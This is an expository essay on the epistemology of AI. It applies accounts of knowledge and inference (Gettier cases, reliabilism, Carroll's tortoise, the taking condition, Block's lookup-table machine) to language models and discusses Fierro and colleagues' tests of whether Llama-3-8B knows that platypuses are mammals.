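# Can AI systems know or reason? Warrant, and the difference between performing and justifying an inference

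## What knowing and inferring require

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can know or reason depends partly on the system and partly on what "know" and "reason" mean. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, deals with the second part. The systems in question are mostly language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which answer factual questions, solve puzzles and write proofs, often correctly. On almost any account, knowing something takes more than being right about it, and a process that nobody would call reasoning can still produce a correct conclusion. Philosophers disagree about what else knowing and reasoning require, so whether a given system meets the requirements depends a good deal on which account one accepts.

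Knowledge here means knowing that something is true, such as that the shop is open or that 17 is a prime number. Knowing a person and knowing how to ride a bicycle raise different problems.

### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

Discussions usually start from a three-part definition of knowledge. Ann knows that the shop is open if it is open, she believes that it is, and she is justified in believing it. The third part excludes lucky guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails, which it does. William's belief is true, but he doesn't know that the coin will land tails because he has no justification for believing it.

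Justification does not exclude all luck, though. Suppose you walk past a wall clock that reads 9:12 and come to believe that it is 9:12. You are right, but the clock stopped the day before. Your belief is true and you have good reason for it, since clocks have rarely misled you, yet hardly anyone would say that you know the time. The case goes back to Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948), and this version appears on the Cambridge Blog.

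Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, made cases of this kind famous. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too, without realising it, has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Both assumptions are hard to give up. Smith's deduction contains no mistake. He sees that the conclusion follows and believes it for that reason, so even a faultless inference can fail to produce knowledge.

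Adding a requirement that the belief not be inferred from any falsehood doesn't exclude all of these cases, because some seem to involve no inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James, who looks across a park at what he takes to be a dog. It is actually a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by looking, but a real dog happens to be standing a few feet away, out of his sight. James is right that there is a dog in the park, and arguably he formed that belief just by looking, without inferring it from anything.

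### Reliability, safety, skill

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) instead proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Such processes include perception, memory and good reasoning, but not wishful thinking or hunches. Justification comes in degrees, so a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards justifies a belief more than a distant glimpse does. Even excellent reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises, so Goldman requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are.

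As Goldman acknowledged, it is hard to say which process produced a belief. Reading clocks is a reliable process, but reading the stopped clock is not. Anyone assessing a language model's reliability must likewise choose whether to consider answering questions, arithmetic, or adding two-digit numbers. A belief produced by a reliable process can also be true by luck. In another well-known case, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is good and he is right that he is looking at a barn, yet it is very plausible that he does not know it.

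The safety condition is meant to rule out luck directly. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false or, more exactly, if it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. The clock belief is not safe, because if you had looked up a minute later, you would still have believed that it was 9:12 and been wrong. Henry's belief is not safe either, because he might easily have looked at a façade. But it is hard to say which situations count as nearby. Juan Comesaña imagines a party whose host wants to keep Michael away. Judy gives every guest correct directions, but the host will move the party if she sees Michael. One guest very nearly came dressed as Michael. That guest could easily have ended up with a false belief about where the party is, but he seems to know where it is. A defender of safety can reply that the situation in which he wears the costume is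 not nearby in the relevant sense, but then has to explain what that sense is.

Mathematics raises a different problem. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so every belief in one passes the test as worded. Goldman describes a character, Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of "utterly confused reasoning". Goldman uses the case against an older theory, but it is just as much a problem for this test. To exclude Nelson, the test has to require that his method could not easily have led him to a false answer on a similar problem. This version is also more useful for judging a machine that does arithmetic.

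Ernest Sosa, who had proposed the safety condition, later treated knowledge as a kind of achievement, an approach known as virtue epistemology. An archer may shoot skilfully but hit the target by luck, as when one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot, or a belief, apt when it succeeds because of skill, and he identifies knowledge with apt belief. This explains why the stopped clock does not give you knowledge, since you read it competently but were right by coincidence. The account has more trouble with Henry, who seems to recognise a real barn by ordinary competence. Sosa accepts that Henry knows, but says he lacks a further good, "reflective knowledge". Applying the account to a language model requires deciding whether the model's skill explains a correct answer, or the skill of the people whose text it learned from.

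By the 1990s some philosophers suspected that knowledge could not be defined as true belief plus further conditions. Linda Zagzebski described a way to construct a counterexample to any definition of the form "justified true belief plus X", so long as X does not itself guarantee truth. One starts with a justified false belief that meets X, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) instead treats knowledge as a basic state of mind and uses it to explain other notions. For Williamson, a person's evidence consists of what the person knows. Knowledge still entails truth, and Williamson still thinks it must be safe. But if he is right that knowledge can't be built out of components, we can't test whether a machine has it by checking for the components one at a time.

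The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any of these repairs fully defines knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) uses five different definitions to apply epistemology to language models.

### Must the believer have access to the reasons?

Internalism is the view that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer's reflection, though some internalists require only that it belong to the believer's mental life. Reliabilism denies this. The standard example used to support internalism is Laurence BonJour's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New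 York. BonJour expects us to find this belief unjustified because Norman can see no basis for it.

Amia Srinivasan replies with a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner with a friend's family and comes away sure that the host is racist, though she can't point to anything he said or did. He is racist, and she has responded to subtle cues without being aware of them. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows. But Nour, much like Norman, has a reliable sensitivity that she can't account for, so anyone who accepts one belief and rejects the other needs to explain the difference.

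Goldman's own, more ordinary example is that people remember facts long after they have forgotten the evidence for them. They may be unable to defend such a belief, but Goldman still counts it as justified because it came from good evidence through reliable memory. Much of what anyone knows is like this. Fred Dretske made a similar point about animals, asking what a justification would add if a frog or a dog inherits a reliable way of forming beliefs.

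For a machine, this choice matters more than most of the repairs to the definition. Imagine a program that answers medical questions correctly 98 times in 100 but has no access to what makes its answers right. A reliabilist can call the answers justified, if they express beliefs at all, but an internalist who requires access cannot, however accurate the program is. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) argues that language models increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but lack access to the reasons why their information is well founded. Hila uses the example of the existence of transfinite numbers, which are larger than any finite number. One can accept the result on trust or follow the proof, and only following the proof gives what Hila calls reflective knowledge. On this account, models reliably pass on what people have already reasoned out.

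The distinction is good, but the claims about models are less secure. Hila argues that models lack access to reasons mainly from how networks learn, not from tests of what a trained model can report about its own workings. The picture of pure transmission is also hard to reconcile with models' ability to write valid step-by-step proofs for advanced competition problems, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. When a model writes a valid proof, its output at least contains the reasons, whether or not the model has access to them in Hila's sense.

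"Warrant" often means whatever makes a true belief good enough to be knowledge, but writers use the word differently. Alvin Plantinga uses it in roughly this sense and argues that a belief has warrant when it comes from faculties that are working properly, in an environment that suits them, and according to a design that aims at truth. Tyler Burge uses the word for a wider category that includes both justification and entitlement. Justification consists of reasons that the believer can access. Entitlement requires no such access, and it covers our everyday reliance on our eyes and on what other people tell us. A false belief can have warrant in Burge's sense.

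### Having good reasons and believing for them

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores all of it. She concludes that the neighbourhood is dangerous only when a black cat crosses the street in front of her, because she is superstitious. Ingrid has propositional justification, which means that good reasons for the claim are available to her, but she lacks doxastic justification, which requires believing the claim because of those reasons. Knowledge seems to need the doxastic kind.

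Ingrid's belief lacks the right basing, which is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. Many philosophers think basing is at least partly causal. Goldman points out that a person may justifiably believe one thing and also believe that a second thing follows from it, yet believe the second because of some unrelated cause, never having put the two together. So the fact that someone has a good reason for a true conclusion does not show that the reason led them to believe it, and finding out whether it did requires looking at causes.

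A defeater is information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. If a colleague you trust tells you that the office clock has been stuck since yesterday, you are no longer justified in relying on it, even if the colleague is mistaken and the clock runs perfectly. Goldman saw that defeaters are a problem for reliabilism. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are inventions. Jones has every reason to trust them but goes on believing his memories, which are in fact accurate and come from a reliable process. Simple reliabilism counts these beliefs as justified, which seems wrong. Goldman therefore added that a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available, such as taking the contrary evidence into account, that would have led to dropping the belief. Amended this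 way, even reliabilism requires a believer or a machine to respond properly to contrary evidence as well as have a good record.

### Arguments and acts of inference

An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish live in water; whales are fish; so whales live in water" is valid but not sound, because whales are not fish, yet its conclusion is true. Smith's argument about the coins is also valid but not sound, and has a true conclusion.

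Validity and soundness are properties of arguments, and an argument can exist without anyone reasoning through it. Inferring happens at a particular time, in someone or something. A woman who sees wet streets in the morning may conclude that it rained in the night. Her inference is reasonable but not valid, since a street-cleaning lorry could have wet them. Nelson may have had a sound proof on his shelf but reached its conclusion through muddled reasoning.

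Performing an inference means moving from premises to a conclusion by some process, whether or not one can give the reasons. Justifying an inference means having or giving reasons that show the premises support the conclusion. Consider a chess master who glances at a position and sees at once that the knight has to move, but cannot say why. The master reached the move by a process shaped by years of play. If the master would choose differently with one pawn on another square, that is some evidence that the process responds to what matters on the board. A good move by itself would be weaker evidence, since the master might be remembering a famous game. Millière and Buckner make the same point about language models, whose training text may contain thousands of chess games. An hour later, the master works out that the knight move wins the queen, and now has a justification for the inference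 as well.

That analysis need not describe what happened at the first glance. It may be a post-hoc rationalisation, a set of reasons produced for an answer already settled on other grounds, but its chess can still be correct.

Some philosophers would not count the glance as inference. Paul Boghossian, for example, requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw it for that reason. Millière and Buckner explain that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such accounts too intellectual, because they exclude unconscious reasoning and most animal reasoning. Performing an inference, as the term is used here, requires less than Boghossian's account does.

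### How language models, reasoning models and agents work

A language model is a large network of simple units joined by numerical weights. Developers feed it text, have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. After training on up to trillions of words, the network continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a likely one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Given "To be or not to", it will most likely continue with "be". In each round, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens, which lets the network connect a pronoun such as "it"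 with the noun it stands for. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model only predicts text and therefore cannot reason. Prediction was the training target, which does not fully describe what the trained network does.

A reasoning model is given extra training to write intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each piece of that text becomes input for what follows, so the model can solve problems that require too many sequential steps for a single pass through the network. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. It receives the result of each action as new text before it acts again, so its conclusions can depend on evidence that was not in its training data.

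### Four questions to ask of a case

Asking whether a machine "knows" an answer combines several questions that are easier to consider separately: what the machine produced, what caused it to produce that, what would support the answer, and who holds that support.

When a chess master makes a move, the move is the product, the master's practised eye is the cause, and the line of play that wins the queen is the support. Perhaps nobody holds that support at the moment of moving, although a spectator with a chess program might. With a language model, more parties might hold the support: the model, a tool that checked the output, engineers who measured how often the system is right, or a reader who already knows the subject. Their grounds can differ in kind. An engineer with a long record of correct answers has a reason to trust the next one without being able to say why it is true, while a reader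 who can follow the proof doesn't need the record.

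## Two thought experiments about inference: Carroll's tortoise and Block's stored conversations

To follow a proof, one has to accept its premises and also draw the conclusion, and it is hard to say what that last step consists of. Lewis Carroll, who wrote the Alice books and also wrote on logic, made this difficulty the subject of a comic dialogue, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. In their introduction to the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that it received no reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

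### A conclusion that never arrives

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, sat down on its back and taken out a notebook. The Tortoise dictates a small piece of reasoning from Euclid, which in modern wording goes like this:

(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
(B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.
(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

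Achilles agrees that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise describes two readers who might not accept Z. One doubts A or B but grants that Z would follow from them. The other accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles dismisses both readers, but the Tortoise asks him to treat it as the second reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles asks it to grant the statement that this reader rejects:

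(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it down. Now it has to accept Z, says Achilles, because Z follows from A, B and C. But that is a further "if" statement, the Tortoise points out, and someone might fail to see that it is true. So Achilles writes it down as well:

(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Logic would now take it "by the throat". The Tortoise answers that anything Logic has to tell it is worth writing down, so Achilles writes it down as E. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

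Each new line is the claim that if all the lines above it are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise won't accept Z until it has accepted the next line, and there is always a next line, so it never accepts Z.

The Tortoise's excuse is a bad one. Validity doesn't depend on what anyone accepts, so Z follows from A and B whether or not the Tortoise has accepted C. C is unnecessary if the original argument is valid and false if it isn't, so Achilles goes wrong as soon as he treats it as a missing premise. The regress therefore doesn't undermine Euclid's argument. But by the end the Tortoise has accepted over a thousand relevant, true statements and still hasn't drawn the conclusion. This suggests that inferring is something a thinker does, and that a rule of inference must be able to work in some way other than as another of the thinker's beliefs.

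Modus ponens is the rule that lets you infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Saving that sentence in a text file doesn't make a computer deduce anything, but a program can apply the rule without containing the sentence. A language model might therefore explain modus ponens perfectly and still, like the Tortoise, fail to draw the conclusion. It might also apply the rule well but explain it badly.

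### The taking condition

If inferring is something a thinker does, it must be more than one belief causing another. Remembering that it rained might put someone in a gloomy mood, and the mood might lead them to believe that the day will go badly, but they haven't inferred that from the rain. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) describes a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. Boghossian counts this as an inference because the man takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason, a requirement known as the taking condition.

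The condition has several points in its favour. It distinguishes the man's conclusion about the streets from the gloomy one. It also explains why we criticise people for reasoning badly, since they took something to be a good reason when it wasn't. And it would account for basing, because someone who draws a conclusion from certain premises believes it on the basis of those premises.

If a taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks very much like Carroll's C. The man now has three beliefs, two about the rain and one about what they support, and he still has to get from these to the wet streets. If he gets there by inference, the condition applies again, and he needs another belief that all three support the conclusion. Critics say that this restarts the regress. Defenders can reply that the taking is not an extra premise, and perhaps not a belief at all but a kind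 of intuition, or a part of following a rule. They then have to explain, without describing another inference, how the taking leads the thinker to the conclusion, and this has proved difficult. Boghossian comes to think that inference poses a hard problem comparable to the hard problem of consciousness.

Others, such as Wright (2012), would drop the condition. Wright argues for this by comparing inference with rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference, though without claiming that it is incoherent. Even the rain example is hard to reconcile with the condition. In later work, Boghossian observes that quick inferences of this kind seem to involve no taking state, although an adult could certainly have the thought if asked.

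A language model would need beliefs, or something close enough to beliefs, to meet the taking condition, and philosophers disagree about whether any model has them. Millière and Buckner point out that if models have none, then on an account like Boghossian's they can't reason, however well they do on tests. A model would also have to register that its premises support its conclusion, and reach the conclusion because it registers this. Writing "therefore" between two sentences is not enough, since a model could learn where people put the word without registering any support.

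### Inferring without knowing why

Boghossian connects inference with self-awareness: people who reason are aware, or could become aware, of why they are moving from some beliefs to others. Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* offers cases in which the reasoner couldn't become aware of this. You are queuing at the post office, listening to the clerk explain prices to a customer, and it strikes you that she is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the parcels, but you couldn't say so. In another case, you usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you stop after one and decide that the pizza is yucky. You don't realise that you are reacting to the salt, the greasy look, moral arguments about meat that have begun to bother you, and the fact that someone you dislike loves pepperoni.

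Siegel counts both as inferences because the conclusions are only as good as what they rest on. If the clerk handles parcels gently only out of habit, her gentleness is a poor reason to think she is kind. A rival's fondness for pepperoni is a poor reason to think badly of a pizza, and the pizza's saltiness is perhaps a better one. A critic who says these are just reactions would have difficulty explaining why we can call them reasonable or unreasonable. The clerk case resembles that of Nour, who noticed her host's racism without being able to say how.

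If Siegel is right, a language model's inability to report what led to its answer doesn't show that it made no inference. But Siegel is writing about thinkers who have psychological states to reason from and whose reasoning counts for or against them, and people disagree about whether a language model is such a thinker.

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) ask how inference differs psychologically from association, leaving aside what makes a conclusion justified. Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously notice the front door opening, but a moment later you believe that your roommate is home. Your roommate is hardly ever there, and your landlord is the person who usually opens the door, so association should have brought the landlord to mind. But you know that the landlord is abroad, and it looks as though you used that knowledge, quickly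 and unconsciously, to infer that your roommate was home.

They also cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, masked so that nobody consciously saw it, and this made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process. A simple association from reading the two together should have worked in both directions, but the effect occurred only in the direction that modus ponens allows.

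Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic process a bare inferential transition, in which one sentence-like mental representation leads to another because a logical rule built into the system fits the structure of both. The rule applies regardless of content, so it works for premises about chairs as well as premises about couches. A routine that always went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would follow a rule, but not a logical one, because it would be useless for any other subject. Inferences also respond to evidence. If you learned that bananas were really red, you would stop concluding that things are yellow because they are bananas. An association, such as nausea at a food you ate before falling ill, doesn't go away when you learn that the food was harmless. It fades only with new experiences, in which the two things repeatedly occur apart (extinction) or one of them comes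 to go with something of the opposite emotional value (counterconditioning).

This is a good answer to the Tortoise. A rule built into the way a mind works is not a statement in the notebook, so the thinker can use it without first accepting it. But the account covers only performing an inference. A mind could have a bad rule built in, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that they are not explaining what justifies anything. To satisfy the account, a model would need internal representations with separable parts, roughly as sentences have words, and procedures that act on how those parts fit together.

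Nicholas Shea, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, draws a broader distinction between two kinds of computation. In a content-specific computation, whether a step is good depends on the particular contents involved. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" is doing this, and what it has learned won't help it complete other proverbs. A non-content-specific computation, such as inference by modus ponens, applies the same procedure whatever the subject matter. People seem to use both kinds. To perform the second kind, a model would have to treat premises about invented animals just as it treats premises about dogs. Researchers can test this by changing the wording of puzzles.

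Cameron Buckner has the least demanding standard for inference, because he wants to include animals. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) retells his example of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions don't normally hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness who sees a giraffe in the sand recognises that the situation is like earlier safe ones in the respect that matters, and attacks. She does this without using sentences or applying a rule of logic. Buckner regards this as a refined form of association, and sees no sharp boundary between association and inference. A model would meet his standard if its internal processes picked up on the structure of a new case and used it in a general way, instead of triggering a memorised response. A network could meet this standard much more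 easily than the taking condition, and could do so without being able to justify anything.

### Block's machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would give excellent answers but fail even Buckner's test. Descartes had thought that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, and in 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether their conversation could pass for a human's. Block's machine, which philosophers often call Blockhead, would pass Turing's test. Its makers have worked out in advance every conversation, up to a certain length, that a person could have with it, and have stored a sensible reply for each point in each conversation. When someone types a message, the machine only looks up the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply.

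Suppose you tell Blockhead that all of Ann's sisters are doctors and that Beth is Ann's sister, and then ask what Beth does. It prints "She's a doctor." Whoever filled in that row of the table drew that conclusion, not Blockhead. If you say "plumbers" instead, the machine finds another row and answers "plumber". You can usually find out whether a system responds to premises by changing them and seeing if the answer changes, as with the chess master and the pawn. That test fails here because Blockhead has a row for every change you could make, so behaviour, however good, does not entail inference.

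How big would the table have to be? Suppose that at each word of a message there are on average ten sensible ways to go on. There are then 10^10, or ten billion, possible ten-word messages. The machine's own replies are fixed, so they don't add any possibilities, but each message multiplies the number of conversations by ten billion:

| Messages typed by the person | Possible conversations |
|---|---|
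| 1 | 10^10 |
| 2 | 10^20 |
| 4 | 10^40 |
| 8 | 10^80 |

With b ways to continue at each word, w words in a message and k messages, the table needs about b^(wk) rows. If each message has ten words and each word has ten possible continuations, eight messages, or about half a minute of speech, require as many rows as there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. With only two choices per word, the table reaches that size by the 27th message.

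No physical system could store all the conversations in Block's table. His example still counts against the claim that reasoning simply consists in behaving the right way, because a claim about what reasoning is has to hold for imaginary machines too. It does follow that a real system that copes with long and unpredictable exchanges must be using a method that needs less storage than a table of complete answers. Its good conversation doesn't tell us what that method is.

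Language models are not Blockheads. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and a table for just two messages would have about six million rows for each of those bits. Millière and Buckner cite research showing that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and that they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A table of old text can't explain new sentences that are also correct. Correctness matters here because a program that picks words at random also writes new sentences.

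A more careful sceptic can accept all this and still hold that models interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases well when these lie close to many examples in the training data and do badly on cases further away. Such a system would be far more flexible than Blockhead but might still apply no general rule. To find out whether a model applies one, researchers need to test it on problems far from its training examples and examine what happens inside the network.

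### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the argument that a model can't be reasoning because it only predicts the next token. Some people conclude from this argument that there is no need to look at how the model works. The argument mistakes the training target for a full description of the network. It also overlooks later training, which rewards models for other things, such as answers that people prefer.

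Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals to leave descendants, but knowing this doesn't tell us how an eye works. We learn that an eye focuses light by examining eyes. Similarly, the easiest way for a network to predict the last line of a worked calculation might be to do the calculation, but we can't tell from the training goal whether a given network learned to do that or found a simpler method.

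None of this shows that models reason, or that every argument from how a model is built is bad. Mathematicians can prove that certain networks, under certain conditions, cannot carry out certain computations, and a model's skill in conversation would not refute such a proof. The fallacy is inferring directly from a model's training goal that it cannot reason.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) give a more sophisticated argument from word statistics in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. But thinkers are by nature rational, so ChatGPT doesn't think. They count a thinker as rational if its premises support its conclusions in most cases, so people's ordinary mistakes don't refute the claim that thinkers are rational. To show that ChatGPT would not be rational, they say that a model's starting beliefs,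 if it had any, would be about patterns in words. It would go from something like "the word 'Paris' often follows 'the capital of France is'" to the conclusion that Paris is the capital of France, which confuses a word with the thing it stands for. If the model's conclusions were also about words, it might reason correctly, but only about words.

The first claim is open to doubt. People who write about France mostly know its capital, so patterns in their writing are some evidence about France. We learn most of our geography from other people's words. The claim also depends on the assumption that a model trained on word patterns could only have beliefs about word patterns, which is close to the redescription fallacy.

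Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the second claim instead. They argue that irrational thinkers make bad inferences, and that bad inferences are still inferences, so a model that was irrational would still be thinking. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. They check this against three theories. On Boghossian's theory, someone who mistakes a bad reason for a good one has still taken it to be a reason. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, the built-in rule could be a fallacy, such as going from "if p then q" and "q" to "p". On Buckner's, a lioness who fails to notice that the sand is a little too shallow, and is kicked in the head as a result, has still made an inference.

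The reply is convincing about individual mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang had a more extreme case in mind, a supposed thinker whose premises never support its conclusions. The pupil's faulty step looks like an inference partly because the pupil gets other steps right. If nothing on the page followed from anything else, the teacher might well wonder whether the pupil was doing mathematics at all. How we judge this case depends on our theory of inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind might have a rule built in but hardly ever manage to act on it because of constant interference. Anyone who identifies reasoning by its results will find that much harder to accept.

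Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if models think at all, they only associate and don't make inferences. They judge this by the ways one can change a model's behaviour. More training on ordinary text works like extinction: a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop putting "furiously" after "sleep" once it has seen enough other sentences. Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a reply such as "that's a stupid question". Changing how randomly the software picks words doesn't act on any particular step of thought. They admit that conversation, where a user can give the model reasons, looks different. Shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. But a model's weights don't change during a conversation, and Gottlieb and colleagues think its beliefs, if it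 has any, are stored in those weights. So, in their view, nothing the user says can become a belief, or a reason on which the model acts.

The argument depends mostly on this last step, which is also its weakest. Someone who hears that the landlord is abroad can reason with that information even if they forget it for good a minute later. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. During a conversation, the user's text changes the activity in the network but not the weights, and a passing judgement might be found in that activity. A model that is told all bananas in a certain story are red can stop concluding that a banana in the story is yellow. That is the kind of change Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect in an inference. A rule could produce this change even though the weights are fixed, but the change doesn't prove that one does.

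### Is simulated reasoning reasoning?

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) takes the opposite side. Kempt and Lavie understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that it can be purely behavioural. Reasoning models learned to imitate people thinking aloud, and they solve problems by writing out steps, testing them, finding mistakes and trying again. Kempt and Lavie compare this with how children learn to reason, largely by copying others before they grasp the principles. They don't think that models understand what they write, and they grant that a model's reasoning can break down for lack of common sense, or because one wrong step spoils everything after it. They still consider what models do real reasoning, and a part of what human reasoners do.

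Simulating addition produces an actual sum, but simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet, so calling a process simulated reasoning doesn't show whether it is actual reasoning. If reasoning is more like addition, then a good enough imitation of reasoning is reasoning. This is plausible for performing an inference, but less plausible for justifying one if justification requires understanding why the premises support the conclusion.

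Blockhead is a problem for Kempt and Lavie's claim that reasoning is purely behavioural. Its table could contain imitations of thinking aloud, with false starts and corrections, and its behaviour would then match a reasoning model's exactly. Kempt and Lavie could exclude it because the intellectual capacity behind its answers belonged to the people who filled in the table, but then reasoning would depend on where the answers come from as well as on behaviour. Their case is stronger if it rests on how reasoning models work. Such a model has no finished conversation to look up, and the steps it writes can contribute to the answer, although it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

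## Does a language model know that platypuses are mammals?

In 2024, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small language model Meta had released that spring, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. Far better models have since replaced it, but the example is still useful because Fierro's group applied several definitions of knowledge to the same answers and reached different conclusions.

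### Five definitions of knowledge

They took each definition from a philosopher and turned it into a test for a model:

| Definition | Philosopher cited | What the model has to do | Does Llama-3-8B know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | Be confident of the statement, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies it is false | No |
| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | Be confident of the statement and provide a rationale for it | Yes |
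| Basic state | Timothy Williamson | Have the statement in its "knowledge bank" | Yes, if the bank contains whatever the model states |
| Intellectual virtue | Linda Zagzebski | Believe the statement only because it aims at the truth | No verdict |
| Successful prediction | J. L. Austin | Believe the statement, and mostly be right about relevant things that follow from it | Yes |

All the tests except Williamson's also require the statement to be true.

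Llama fails the true-belief test because it accepts that mammals don't lay eggs. Since platypuses do lay eggs, that implies they aren't mammals. This hardly matters on the prediction test, because the claim is true of nearly every mammal. Llama passes the justification test because it could explain its answer step by step, saying that mammals are warm-blooded, have hair or fur and feed their young on milk, and that platypuses share these traits. For the virtue test, Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to the training text behind it and checking whether the model can tell reliable text from unreliable text, but they didn't try this on Llama.

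The contradiction may not be real. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is what linguists call a generic, a generalisation that allows exceptions, just as "birds fly" allows for penguins. On this reading, Llama's three answers are consistent and correct, since platypuses and echidnas are the only mammals that lay eggs. The answers conflict only if "mammals" means "all mammals". Llama's other answers give some support to each reading. In its step-by-step explanation, it wrote that platypuses, unlike most other mammals, lay eggs, and that they belong to a group of egg-laying mammals, the monotremes. But when asked what a mammal is, it listed giving birth to live young among the key characteristics. A better test would ask whether any mammal lays eggs. A model that answered no and still maintained that platypuses are egg-laying mammals would contradict itself.

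Even then, the true-belief test would be too strict. It would require anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a person who believed a single contradiction would know nothing. Sartwell claimed only that nobody can hold a belief in isolation. For example, nobody could believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) and have no other beliefs about numbers.

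The justification test has the opposite fault, because a model can pass it by giving a rationale after it has already answered. Llama's explanation may therefore be a post-hoc rationalisation, in which case Llama has at most propositional justification. Llama also described the platypus's venomous spur as a characteristic of some reptiles, but no reptile has one. This mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, but someone has to decide which steps matter before calling a rationale correct.

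The table gets some of the philosophers' views wrong. Nozick, for example, is famous for defining knowledge without justification. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that you know something if it is true, you believe it, you would not believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true. Fierro and colleagues also say that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition, but Gettier wrote eighteen years before the book came out.

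On Nozick's actual account, Llama may well know that platypuses are mammals, assuming it has beliefs. If platypuses had turned out not to be mammals, zoologists would have written so, and a model trained on their writing would presumably have answered differently. Llama would do worse with facts that change. The footballer Lionel Messi, for example, plays for Inter Miami. If he had left the club last week, a model trained last year that couldn't look the answer up would still name Inter Miami. On Nozick's account, that model doesn't know where Messi plays, even though its answer is right.

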